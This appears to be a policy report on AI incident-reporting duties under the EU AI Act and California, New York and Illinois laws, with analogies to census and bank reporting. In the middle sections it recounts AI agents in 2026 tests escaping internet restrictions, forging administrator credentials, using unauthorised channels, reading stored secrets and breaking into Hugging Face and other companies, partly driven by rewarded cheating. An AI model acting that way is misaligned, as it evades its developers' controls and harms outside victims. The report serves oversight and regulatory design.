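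The Act requires developers to send incident reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI offered model access, the Commission had not decided whether to give it to the AI Office, the wider directorate that contains the office, or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

Other EU laws require separate reports. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a developer's systems and exposes personal data, the developer may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours and also send the AI Office an incident report. Cybersecurity law may require another report to a national agency, although the EU plans a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents. The AI Office removes duplicate requests under the AI Act, but a developer may still have to report the same event under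 several laws.

### Whether 10^25 is too low

Kumar and Manning forecast at least 103 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so the threshold will probably cover many models well behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is already 94 times the threshold, which is about three years of growth at the recent rate of 4.3-fold a year. A new model just above the threshold therefore uses roughly as much training compute as a leading model from 2023, and critics can reasonably ask why such a model needs special scrutiny.

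But such a model is more capable than its size suggests. A threshold ten times higher would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A low threshold also allows earlier notice. The 29-day run in the example passes 10^25 operations with 26 days of training left, but reaches 10^26 only at the end. This matters mainly for runs that grow larger than planned, because a developer that knows a run's size from the start has to notify then, whatever the threshold.

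The objection is stronger against the duties that follow notification. Telling the Commission that a run exceeds 10^25 operations costs a developer little. Testing the model, assessing its risks and tracking incidents cost far more, yet the Act applies all of these duties at the same threshold. A law could instead require a short notice at 10^25 and reserve the heavier duties for models that are larger or show dangerous capabilities. The Commission can raise the threshold as technology changes, but that would also end the early notice for models below the new threshold.

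## US state laws and the AI break-ins of summer 2026

In the United States, the standing legal duties to report on frontier models come from state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and most of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from 1 January 2027. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Only California's law was in force then, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

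### What the three laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Illinois enacted its own law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law's core requirements are substantially the same as those in California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

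All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must count the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, which settles a question BIS had left open. Most duties apply to large developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, such as how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

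Finally, every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents. The three laws define these in the same words, as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

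A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

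| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reasonable grounds to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
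| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

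If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it fails to.

### No notice of a training run

None of the three laws imposes a general duty to announce a training run. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started.

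New York and Illinois come closer to requiring reports of training runs. A large developer may not develop a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file that lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials will therefore know which large companies build frontier models there, but not when a training run begins or how large it is. Both laws let the agency ask for more information in the statement. Officials might try to add planned runs, but a developer could object that the legislature meant the statement to cover only corporate details.

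The threshold also excludes some strong models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, so Anthropic would not have to send any of the three states a release or incident report on those models. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it.

### One incident, four recipients

Developers publish their safety frameworks and release reports on their own websites. California and New York require identical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so one web page can satisfy both states with little duplicate work.

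From January 2027, a single incident could require confidential reports to four public bodies: one in California, one in New York and two in Illinois. Each requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. A developer could write one page and send it to all four within 72 hours, which would also meet California's longer deadline. Confidential summaries of internal risk could add twelve filings a year, four for each state, probably with much the same content.

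Deciding whether an event qualifies is harder than sending copies of a report to each state. The laws use the same wording, but an emergency office in California and a financial regulator in New York could interpret "deceptive techniques" differently, as could the courts in each state. A company that decides not to report needs to be confident in that decision under all three states' laws. A company that reports to one state will probably report to the others too, because it would struggle to explain why it had reached a different conclusion from the same words.

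### Accepting a federal report instead

California's law lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a designated federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's incident-reporting section for as long as it does so, even if the federal standard does not require it to send California anything. If it then falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

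Because guidance can qualify, California could give legal force to federal advice that is otherwise voluntary. Suppose CAISI published guidance that developers should report serious incidents within a week, and California designated it. A large developer that had chosen to comply through that guidance could be fined up to $1 million for ignoring it, even though no federal law made it mandatory.

The provision covers only incident reporting. A large developer would still have to publish its framework and send California its summaries of internal risk. New York has a similar provision but requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when filing it, which adds little work.

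In Illinois, complying with a federal standard can replace complying with the whole Act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incident reporting could therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois. The voluntary federal process of 2026 seems unlikely to qualify in any of the three states, because it mainly concerns access to models before release and the White House has not published the framework. Some bills in Congress would instead replace state reporting.

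### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to by any human, they then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

The break-ins involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) first called the unreleased model "pre-release" and clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. The difference matters because state law does not require developers to publish release reports on models they never release.

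The following dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the date of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees AI agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
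| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| 10 July onwards | Agents use exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
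| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role a day after discovering it. If California's law had required a report and the 15 days had begun on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. A 72-hour deadline from the same date would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI's disclosure came before both deadlines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

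But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it. OpenAI may have had to choose between promptly identifying itself and being identified by someone else. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems incident of May. The July disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company does when nobody else knows about an incident.

### Why the law may not have applied

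Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the break-in with the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left the provision on deception, which has three elements that an incident must all meet.

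The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable. The models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's August account strengthens the case somewhat, since the agents forged administrator credentials and communicated through unauthorised channels. Even so, forging a credential to fool a computer is not clearly the same as deceiving the developer.

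The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The break-in began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the evaluation was not meant to produce an attack on a real company.

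The third condition, that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. The break-in caused no injuries and limited financial damage, far less harm than a disaster that kills more than 50 people.

The case on the third element is stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow. The statutes list unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could occur, and the July models did something close to both. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. An attorney general could quote that, although OpenAI could reply that a warning about future models does not show that the July models could have caused a catastrophe.

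A duty with several conditions is much narrower than any one of them suggests. Suppose a company's lawyer estimates the chances of meeting the three elements at 60%, 80% and 30%. If these are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14%. The model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders often cannot establish.

Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the law makes a company determine whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous before it knows whether to report. Officials want incident reports partly to answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced skill in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures, even if nobody has been hurt.

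A wider duty of this kind might have produced a warning before the break-in. If it had covered unauthorised internet access, a report due 15 days after the late-May observation would have arrived by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. A report due 72 hours after the 27 June alert would have arrived ten days before the break-in. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders handling its security response did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and a duty to report cannot help much until someone at the company recognises that there is something to report.

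### What a short report would have left out

California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena listed the questions the form would leave unanswered, some of them from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The table lists their main questions alongside what OpenAI had published by 26 August.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
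|---|---|
| How hard was the test environment to escape? | It described the environment and the flaws the models used |
| Did the task or its incentives push the models to cheat? | In part: some tasks may have had no solution, and training had rewarded similar cheating |
| How did the models differ from those on sale? | They had fewer safeguards, and the main one was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol |
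| How did OpenAI detect the activity, and how quickly? | An alert on 19 July, nine days after the break-in began |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, from May onwards |
| How soon did OpenAI tell those affected? | It told Hugging Face within about a day of finding the connection |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | It admitted missing early signals and promised stronger isolation |
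| When and how would testing of the model resume? | It had locked away the main model and described new safeguards, but gave no restart date |

Arnold and Llerena also asked how much effort it took to regain control, whether any harm was continuing and what remained uncertain about the models. OpenAI answered these questions only in part. It said it had begun stopping the tests on 19 July, and it was still reviewing why its staff had missed the earlier signals.

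The voluntary account went far beyond what the state form asks for, but it took time. On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). Neither those points nor the original post mentioned the warning signs of May and June. OpenAI gave its fullest answers 36 days after the first disclosure, under pressure from security researchers and the rest of the industry. It also had METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report, so readers did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI.

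A legal duty could require an early notice and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where a longer report would interfere with the emergency response, then a thorough report once the company has resolved the problem. They also want regulators to have the power to write detailed rules and to investigate. New York's law partly does this, because its new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. From 2027, the office could put questions like those in the table to every developer that reports one. Such rules would help only with events that meet the narrow definition, unless the office also used its general power to consider further reporting requirements.

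### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure was the first of several. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

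Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI, and Google more than a month after OpenAI. These dates are a poor measure of candour, because a company that discovers an incident late will also disclose it late. A fair comparison would count from the day each company understood what its model had done, which for OpenAI was 20 July. OpenAI's disclosure came eight weeks after 26 May, when the agents first reached the internet without permission.

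Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributes the incidents to a configuration error that connected its models to the internet when the company had told them they were in a simulation. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This account is more useful to a regulator than the number of companies a model entered, because it identifies an error that other developers can check for.

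The report covers only those four cases and leaves out a separate incident that British government testers had reported. OpenAI's first account omitted the earlier warnings. Regulators can guard against both kinds of omission by asking every company about all similar incidents and about any earlier signs.

Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases. If that is right, the cases probably do not meet the deception element, and California's law would not have required Anthropic to report them. The definition can therefore exclude a model that breaks into a company openly, yet might include one that hides a less damaging act from its developer. The compute threshold could exempt Anthropic too.

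The run of disclosures is what one would expect from Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning about silence. Once OpenAI had admitted to a break-in, people had reason to wonder whether other developers were hiding one, so staying silent became riskier. It is equally possible that the other companies searched their records after reading OpenAI's account and found incidents they had missed. In either case, one company's disclosure seems to have led others to disclose without any legal duty to do so, but only after a public attack on an outside victim had started the process.

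### Whether openness attracts scrutiny

Arnold and Llerena argue that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Events after July seem to support this. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two companies to disclose, and Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to both in August. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. The EU's AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

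But these companies had also had serious incidents, which would have interested investigators however the news came out. A fair test would compare OpenAI with a company that kept a similar break-in quiet, but the public cannot identify such a company unless the break-in becomes known. The nearest example is the RubyGems incident, in which OpenAI filed no report with the EU but still faced scrutiny once researchers had found the activity.

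Confidential cooperation may have the opposite effect from public disclosure, because a company can sometimes reduce formal scrutiny by talking to a regulator early. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, which did not concern a break-in, it spared some developers already in close dialogue with it. Arnold and Llerena's argument therefore seems more convincing for public statements than for private contact with officials.

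A legal duty to report can reduce the disadvantage of being open by making every company report, but only if staying silent is risky. The state penalties are small for this purpose. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU AI Act's 3% would be $15 million. If the company thinks officials have a one in four chance of discovering an unreported incident, its expected fine in California is at most $250,000. Responding to a single subpoena could cost more than that. Being caught would also bring embarrassment and lawsuits, so the fine is not the company's only consideration, but it adds little to the pressure the company already faces.

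An incident is much more likely to be discovered if someone outside the AI company can detect it. Hugging Face could detect the attack on its own servers and warn the public, but nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed when the same agents took control of part of OpenAI's internal network. A duty to report is most valuable for incidents that no outsider can see, and the definition in the three state laws covers few of them unless someone is hurt.

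### Whether the duty rewards weak assessments

The summaries of risk from internal use could fill part of this gap, because they cover unreleased models and do not depend on anyone being hurt. But a developer only has to send a summary of "any assessment" it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less if a duty applies only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern about a duty to disclose safety tests.

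If the state or a newspaper judges developers by the number of problems they report, developers have an incentive to look less closely. Suppose two developers have identical models with ten problems each, and one developer's thorough assessment finds eight while the other's superficial one finds two. The thorough developer would look four times as bad. OpenAI's own review shows how a closer look can raise the count. When it looked more closely at its models' activity after the break-in, it found that they had entered several more outside accounts, some of them during other evaluations.

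California's law has a partial safeguard. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and it can be fined for not following that framework. But the developer decides what to promise, so it could comply by promising little and doing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards and asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

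A vague framework does have some disadvantage for a company, since customers, journalists and rival companies can read it. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who tell the state about a violation or a serious danger. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in the company. The auditor will examine the company's internal controls and whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. The audit should expose broken promises, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was demanding enough.

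No published evidence shows that a developer has weakened its assessments because of SB 53, which had been in force for less than a year by December 2026. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing companies' frameworks from before and after the law, or by checking whether companies now run fewer tests on models they keep for internal use. Outside researchers would find the second check hard because the summaries are confidential.

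Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting a problem by not looking for it. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that companies have less to lose by finding a problem. Officials could learn from combined reports how common a problem is, but not which company has it, so these reports suit research better than emergencies.

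Officials would also have to be free to share what they learn. California and Illinois expressly allow them to send incident reports to the federal government, but those provisions do not mention the summaries of internal risk. New York allows its office to share both. If a summary sent to Illinois described a model that could attack computer networks on its own, the state's emergency agency might be unsure whether it could forward the summary to CAISI or the NSA, which are better able to judge the danger.

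## What compulsion does to answers: official surveys and bank reports

Researchers have measured the effects of compulsory reporting in two fields much older than large AI models, official surveys and bank reports. Canada and the United States have each run a household survey in much the same form with and without a legal duty to answer. American banks must report large cash transactions, which are a matter of fact, and must also use their judgment to report suspicious ones. BIS's survey of AI developers in January 2024 was compulsory too, but its results are secret.

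### Canada's voluntary long form

Every five years, Canada used to require a sample of households to complete a long census form with questions on work, education and housing. The government cancelled the requirement in 2010 because it considered the form coercive and intrusive. The 2011 replacement, the National Household Survey, asked nearly the same questions, but answering was voluntary. The long form became compulsory again in 2016.

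Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Census of Population, 2016* gives response rates of 93.8% in 2006, 68.6% in 2011 and 96.9% in 2016. The last two are not quite comparable, because only the 2016 rate weights each household by the number of households it represents. Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* gives a weighted rate of 77.2% for 2011. The return to compulsion raised response by about 20 points with weighting and 28 without. Response to the compulsory census has stayed high since, and Statistics Canada (2026) reported 98.4% for the short and long forms together in 2026.

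The number of completed forms did not fall in 2011, because the government sent the voluntary form to about 30% of households instead of 20%. Multiplied by the response rates, these shares imply that about 20.6% of all households completed the form in 2011, compared with 18.8% in 2006. The larger survey cost an extra C$22 million, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of the change.

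The damage came from differences between the people who answered and those who did not. A simple formula gives the resulting error:

error in the average = share missing × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Suppose officials ask ten AI developers how many serious incidents they had last year. Eight answer, with an average of 2 each, and the two that don't answer had 12 each. The error is 0.2 × (2 − 12) = −2, so despite an 80% response rate, officials estimate an average of 2, half the true average of 4.

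Nield and Nordstrom (2016), in *Response Bias in Voluntary Surveys*, looked for such differences by comparing the 2011 survey with the three previous censuses. They concluded that the 2011 survey under-represented young people and high earners and over-represented women and married people. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The share of women rose only from 50.8% to 50.9%. The share of married adults jumped from 48% to 59%, after falling in the two previous censuses. Non-response alone could explain that jump only if just a quarter or so of the people who did not answer were married. A change in how the data files classified couples may account for part of it.

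Statistics Canada judged the 2011 results acceptable for the country, the provinces and large cities, where it could check them against other sources. Results for small places were worse, and the agency released estimates only for areas where its combined measure of missing households and missing answers was under 50%. Nearly half of Saskatchewan's communities were left without information, according to *Statistics Canada Reports Best Census Since 1666* (2016) by SUMA, an association of the province's towns that had campaigned for the old form. CTV News also reported one doubtful national result, the survey's ranking of the Philippines as the top birthplace of recent immigrants, which did not agree with federal figures.

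People who returned the voluntary form also skipped more questions. Statistics Canada fills gaps with plausible values, a process called imputation, and publishes how often it does so. It imputed 13.6% of answers about occupation in 2011, when the form was voluntary, and 5.3% in 2016, when it was mandatory. For the value of a home, the rate fell from 21.2% to 7.1%. Imputation rose for a few questions, but compulsion produced more complete answers on most of the long form.

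### The American test of 2003

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks similar questions and is compulsory. In 2002 members of Congress, responding to privacy concerns, asked what would happen if it became voluntary. *Meeting 21st Century Demographic Data Needs* (Griffin, Raglin and colleagues, 2003) describes the test that followed.

In March and April 2003 the bureau divided about 140,000 addresses among four sets of mailings, two compulsory and two voluntary. The usual envelope told people that the law required a response. The voluntary version said their response was important to their community, and a letter inside explained that they could decline. Interviewers telephoned households that did not reply, then visited a third of those that still had not responded. The table compares the 51,712 addresses that received the standard voluntary version with the compulsory survey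 a year earlier.

| Measure | Compulsory, 2002 | Voluntary, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation by mail | 59.5% | 38.8% |
| Cooperation by telephone | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Cooperation with a personal visit | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Final response rate | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| Required questions answered | 94.6% | 94.1% |

The result for mail is the most reliable, because some households received the old compulsory mailing in the same two months of 2003. Their cooperation rate was 57.3%, so the difference in wording accounts for about 18.5 points. For telephone calls and visits, the bureau could compare only with the previous year, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* cautions that the test was not a randomised experiment. Later accounts have sometimes exaggerated the result. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *The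 American Community Survey* (2013) describes the 20.7-point drop for mail as a fall in overall response, which fell by 4.2 points.

Interviewers made up most of the difference, but a visit costs about ten times as much as collecting a form by mail or telephone. To keep its estimates equally reliable, the bureau would have had to raise its yearly sample from 3 million addresses to 3.7 million and spend at least $59.2 million (38%) more a year.

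Unlike the Canadians, Americans who chose to take part answered nearly as many questions as respondents did when the survey was mandatory. One possible reason is that interviewers, who can press for an answer unlike a paper form, collected about 59% of the American data when the survey was voluntary, compared with 41% when it was mandatory.

An agency could afford to pursue every AI developer, so the cost of chasing replies matters much less than it does for a census. But if a company still refused, the agency would have no substitute for it, whereas a statistician can make up for a missing household by giving more weight to a similar one. BIS's highest estimate was that 15 developers were over its thresholds. If 14 of them replied, the response rate would be 93%, but the missing company might be the one that officials most need to hear from.

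The tests in both countries measured whether people answered but did not establish whether the answers were true. Nield and Nordstrom mention economist Michael Veall's argument that a voluntary survey may attract fewer false answers because people inclined to lie can decline to take part, an option that compulsion removes. In the American survey, a promise to use answers only for statistics reduces the temptation to lie. An AI regulator could seldom make that promise because it usually wants to be able to act on what it learns.

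### Long forms and unused answers

Direct evidence on companies is scarcer. Hamel and Laniel, two Statistics Canada officials, count more than 350 business, social and institutional surveys a year at their agency alone, but the Canadian and American tests covered only households. In Canada, the gap in skipped questions between the voluntary 2011 survey and the mandatory 2016 one was wider in the second half of the form. The burden of answering may have tired people in the voluntary survey, though the later questions also covered work and housing costs, which are harder to answer or more private.

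Bank reports provide some evidence about businesses. GAO, the audit office of Congress, interviewed companies that file reports on large cash transactions. The companies had difficulty completing certain fields, and police and other investigators told GAO that they rarely used some of them. Those rarely used fields burden companies for little benefit, and an agency can identify them by asking its own investigators what they read. Neither finding shows that overburdened companies enter wrong figures, which would be the most serious objection to a frequent reporting schedule such as the one BIS proposed.

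### Why a bank reports too much

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require American banks to file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must file a suspicious activity report, introduced in 1996, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. Criminals can evade the cash rule by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. Suspicious activity reports depend on the bank's judgment, and lawmakers left "suspicious" vague so that nobody could learn exactly how to avoid being reported.

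*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models mathematically how banks report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can then pay to file a report, which is too short to convey everything it knows. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether it received a report. It fines the bank if it later prosecutes a transaction that the bank failed to report, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

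The bank therefore compares the cost of a report with the fine it risks by staying silent. It will report a transaction that looks innocent if:

fine > cost of a report ÷ (chance that the transaction is laundering × chance that investigators discover it)

Suppose 2% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks innocent then has a 0.23% chance of being laundering, while one that looks suspicious has a 15.5% chance. If a report costs $1,000 and investigators would uncover 10% of unreported laundering, the bank will report suspicious-looking transactions once the fine exceeds about $64,000. If monitoring costs $100 a transaction, the fine must reach $120,000 before monitoring is worthwhile. The bank will report every transaction if the fine exceeds about $4.4 million.

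At that point the reports are useless, because a bank that reports every transaction gives investigators no more idea of where to look than one that reports none. In the model, prosecutions rise with fines at first, then fall back to the level they would have reached without any reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it also pays for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this excessive reporting "crying wolf", and officials call it defensive filing.

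Better investigation lowers the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything. If investigators in the example uncovered 30% of unreported laundering, that fine would be about $1.5 million. Takáts concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and so already puts more pressure on the bank.

Penalties from several enforcers can together exceed the limit. In the original example, one agency could threaten a fine of $1.5 million without harm, but if three agencies could each impose it for the same omission, the total of $4.5 million would make the bank report everything. In a real case that Takáts describes, a prosecutor in Mississippi pursued AmSouth Bank, other banks then feared penalties from too many organisations at once, and the Justice Department centralised such prosecutions. AI developers answer to the EU and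 a growing number of states, so the relevant penalty for them is also the total that a company could face for one missed report.

### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts tested the theory against American figures for 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount of money laundering were roughly stable.

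FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions thought the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This complaint is the best evidence for the theory because it concerns banks' motives. The trends fit the theory but cannot prove it, because nobody assigned different fines to similar banks, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, especially after the attacks of September 2001 changed their priorities.

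An Italian study comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after inspections with that of other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

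The two studies can both be right. In Takáts's model, pressure improves reporting until fines become excessive, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. Inspections also differ from fines because an inspector can show a bank what it has been missing. The Italian result does show that pressure on people who exercise judgment can produce useful reports.

### How much investigators use

Suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the American regulator, have kept growing, from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, when it also received 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Growth alone does not prove defensive filing, because the law now also covers casinos, money transmitters and other non-bank businesses, and crime may have grown too.

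The share of reports that investigators use would be more informative, but no such figure appears to be public for suspicious activity reports. For cash reports, GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search system to look at about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that FinCEN receives "limited data" from law enforcement agencies on how they use the reports. GAO also found that the Justice Department's statistics on this use left out two agencies that track some of it, because the department had no procedure for following up its requests for data.

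FinCEN publishes figures that make the reports look much more useful. In 2025, 88.6% of the criminal cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, had at least one bank report linked to the main subject. But that share can be high even if investigators never open most reports. The share of reports linked to investigations can be much smaller. FinCEN lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named subjects of five FBI programmes in 2025, roughly 0.4% of the year's total. That figure understates use, since more than 460 agencies can search the data.

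The tax agency's figures also allow a comparison between cash reports, which record facts, and suspicious activity reports, which record judgments. Reports from banks and other businesses prompted 11.7% of the agency's new investigations. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report and about one in eleven with a cash report, although filers submit more than four cash reports for each suspicious activity report. A suspicious activity report was therefore about forty times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation. Cash reports were more useful as background, and two-thirds of the agency's new investigations had a main subject who appeared in one.

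Defensive filing has therefore not made suspicious activity reports worthless, at least for tax crime. Factual reports seldom give an investigator a starting point, but they are easy to keep and become useful once there is a name to search for. Governments have tried to get better judgments by giving banks more discretion. Authorities in both the US and Europe moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach because of excessive reporting, according to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported in October that people disagreed about whether FinCEN's latest proposals would make supervision smarter or weaker.

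### Two hundred anomalies

The same problem could arise with AI incidents. Suppose a developer's monitoring tools flag 200 anomalies in a year, such as a model trying to reach a prohibited website, and 4 of them reveal a real danger. Suppose also that an agency has the staff to investigate 10 reports.

If the developer uses its judgment and files 5 reports, 3 of them important, the agency investigates all 5 and finds 3 of the 4 dangers. Suppose instead that heavy penalties for not reporting lead the developer to file 100 reports, including all 4 important ones. If the agency picks 10 at random, it finds 0.4 dangers on average (10 × 4/100), and it finds none about two times in three. It would have to investigate 75 reports to expect to find 3.

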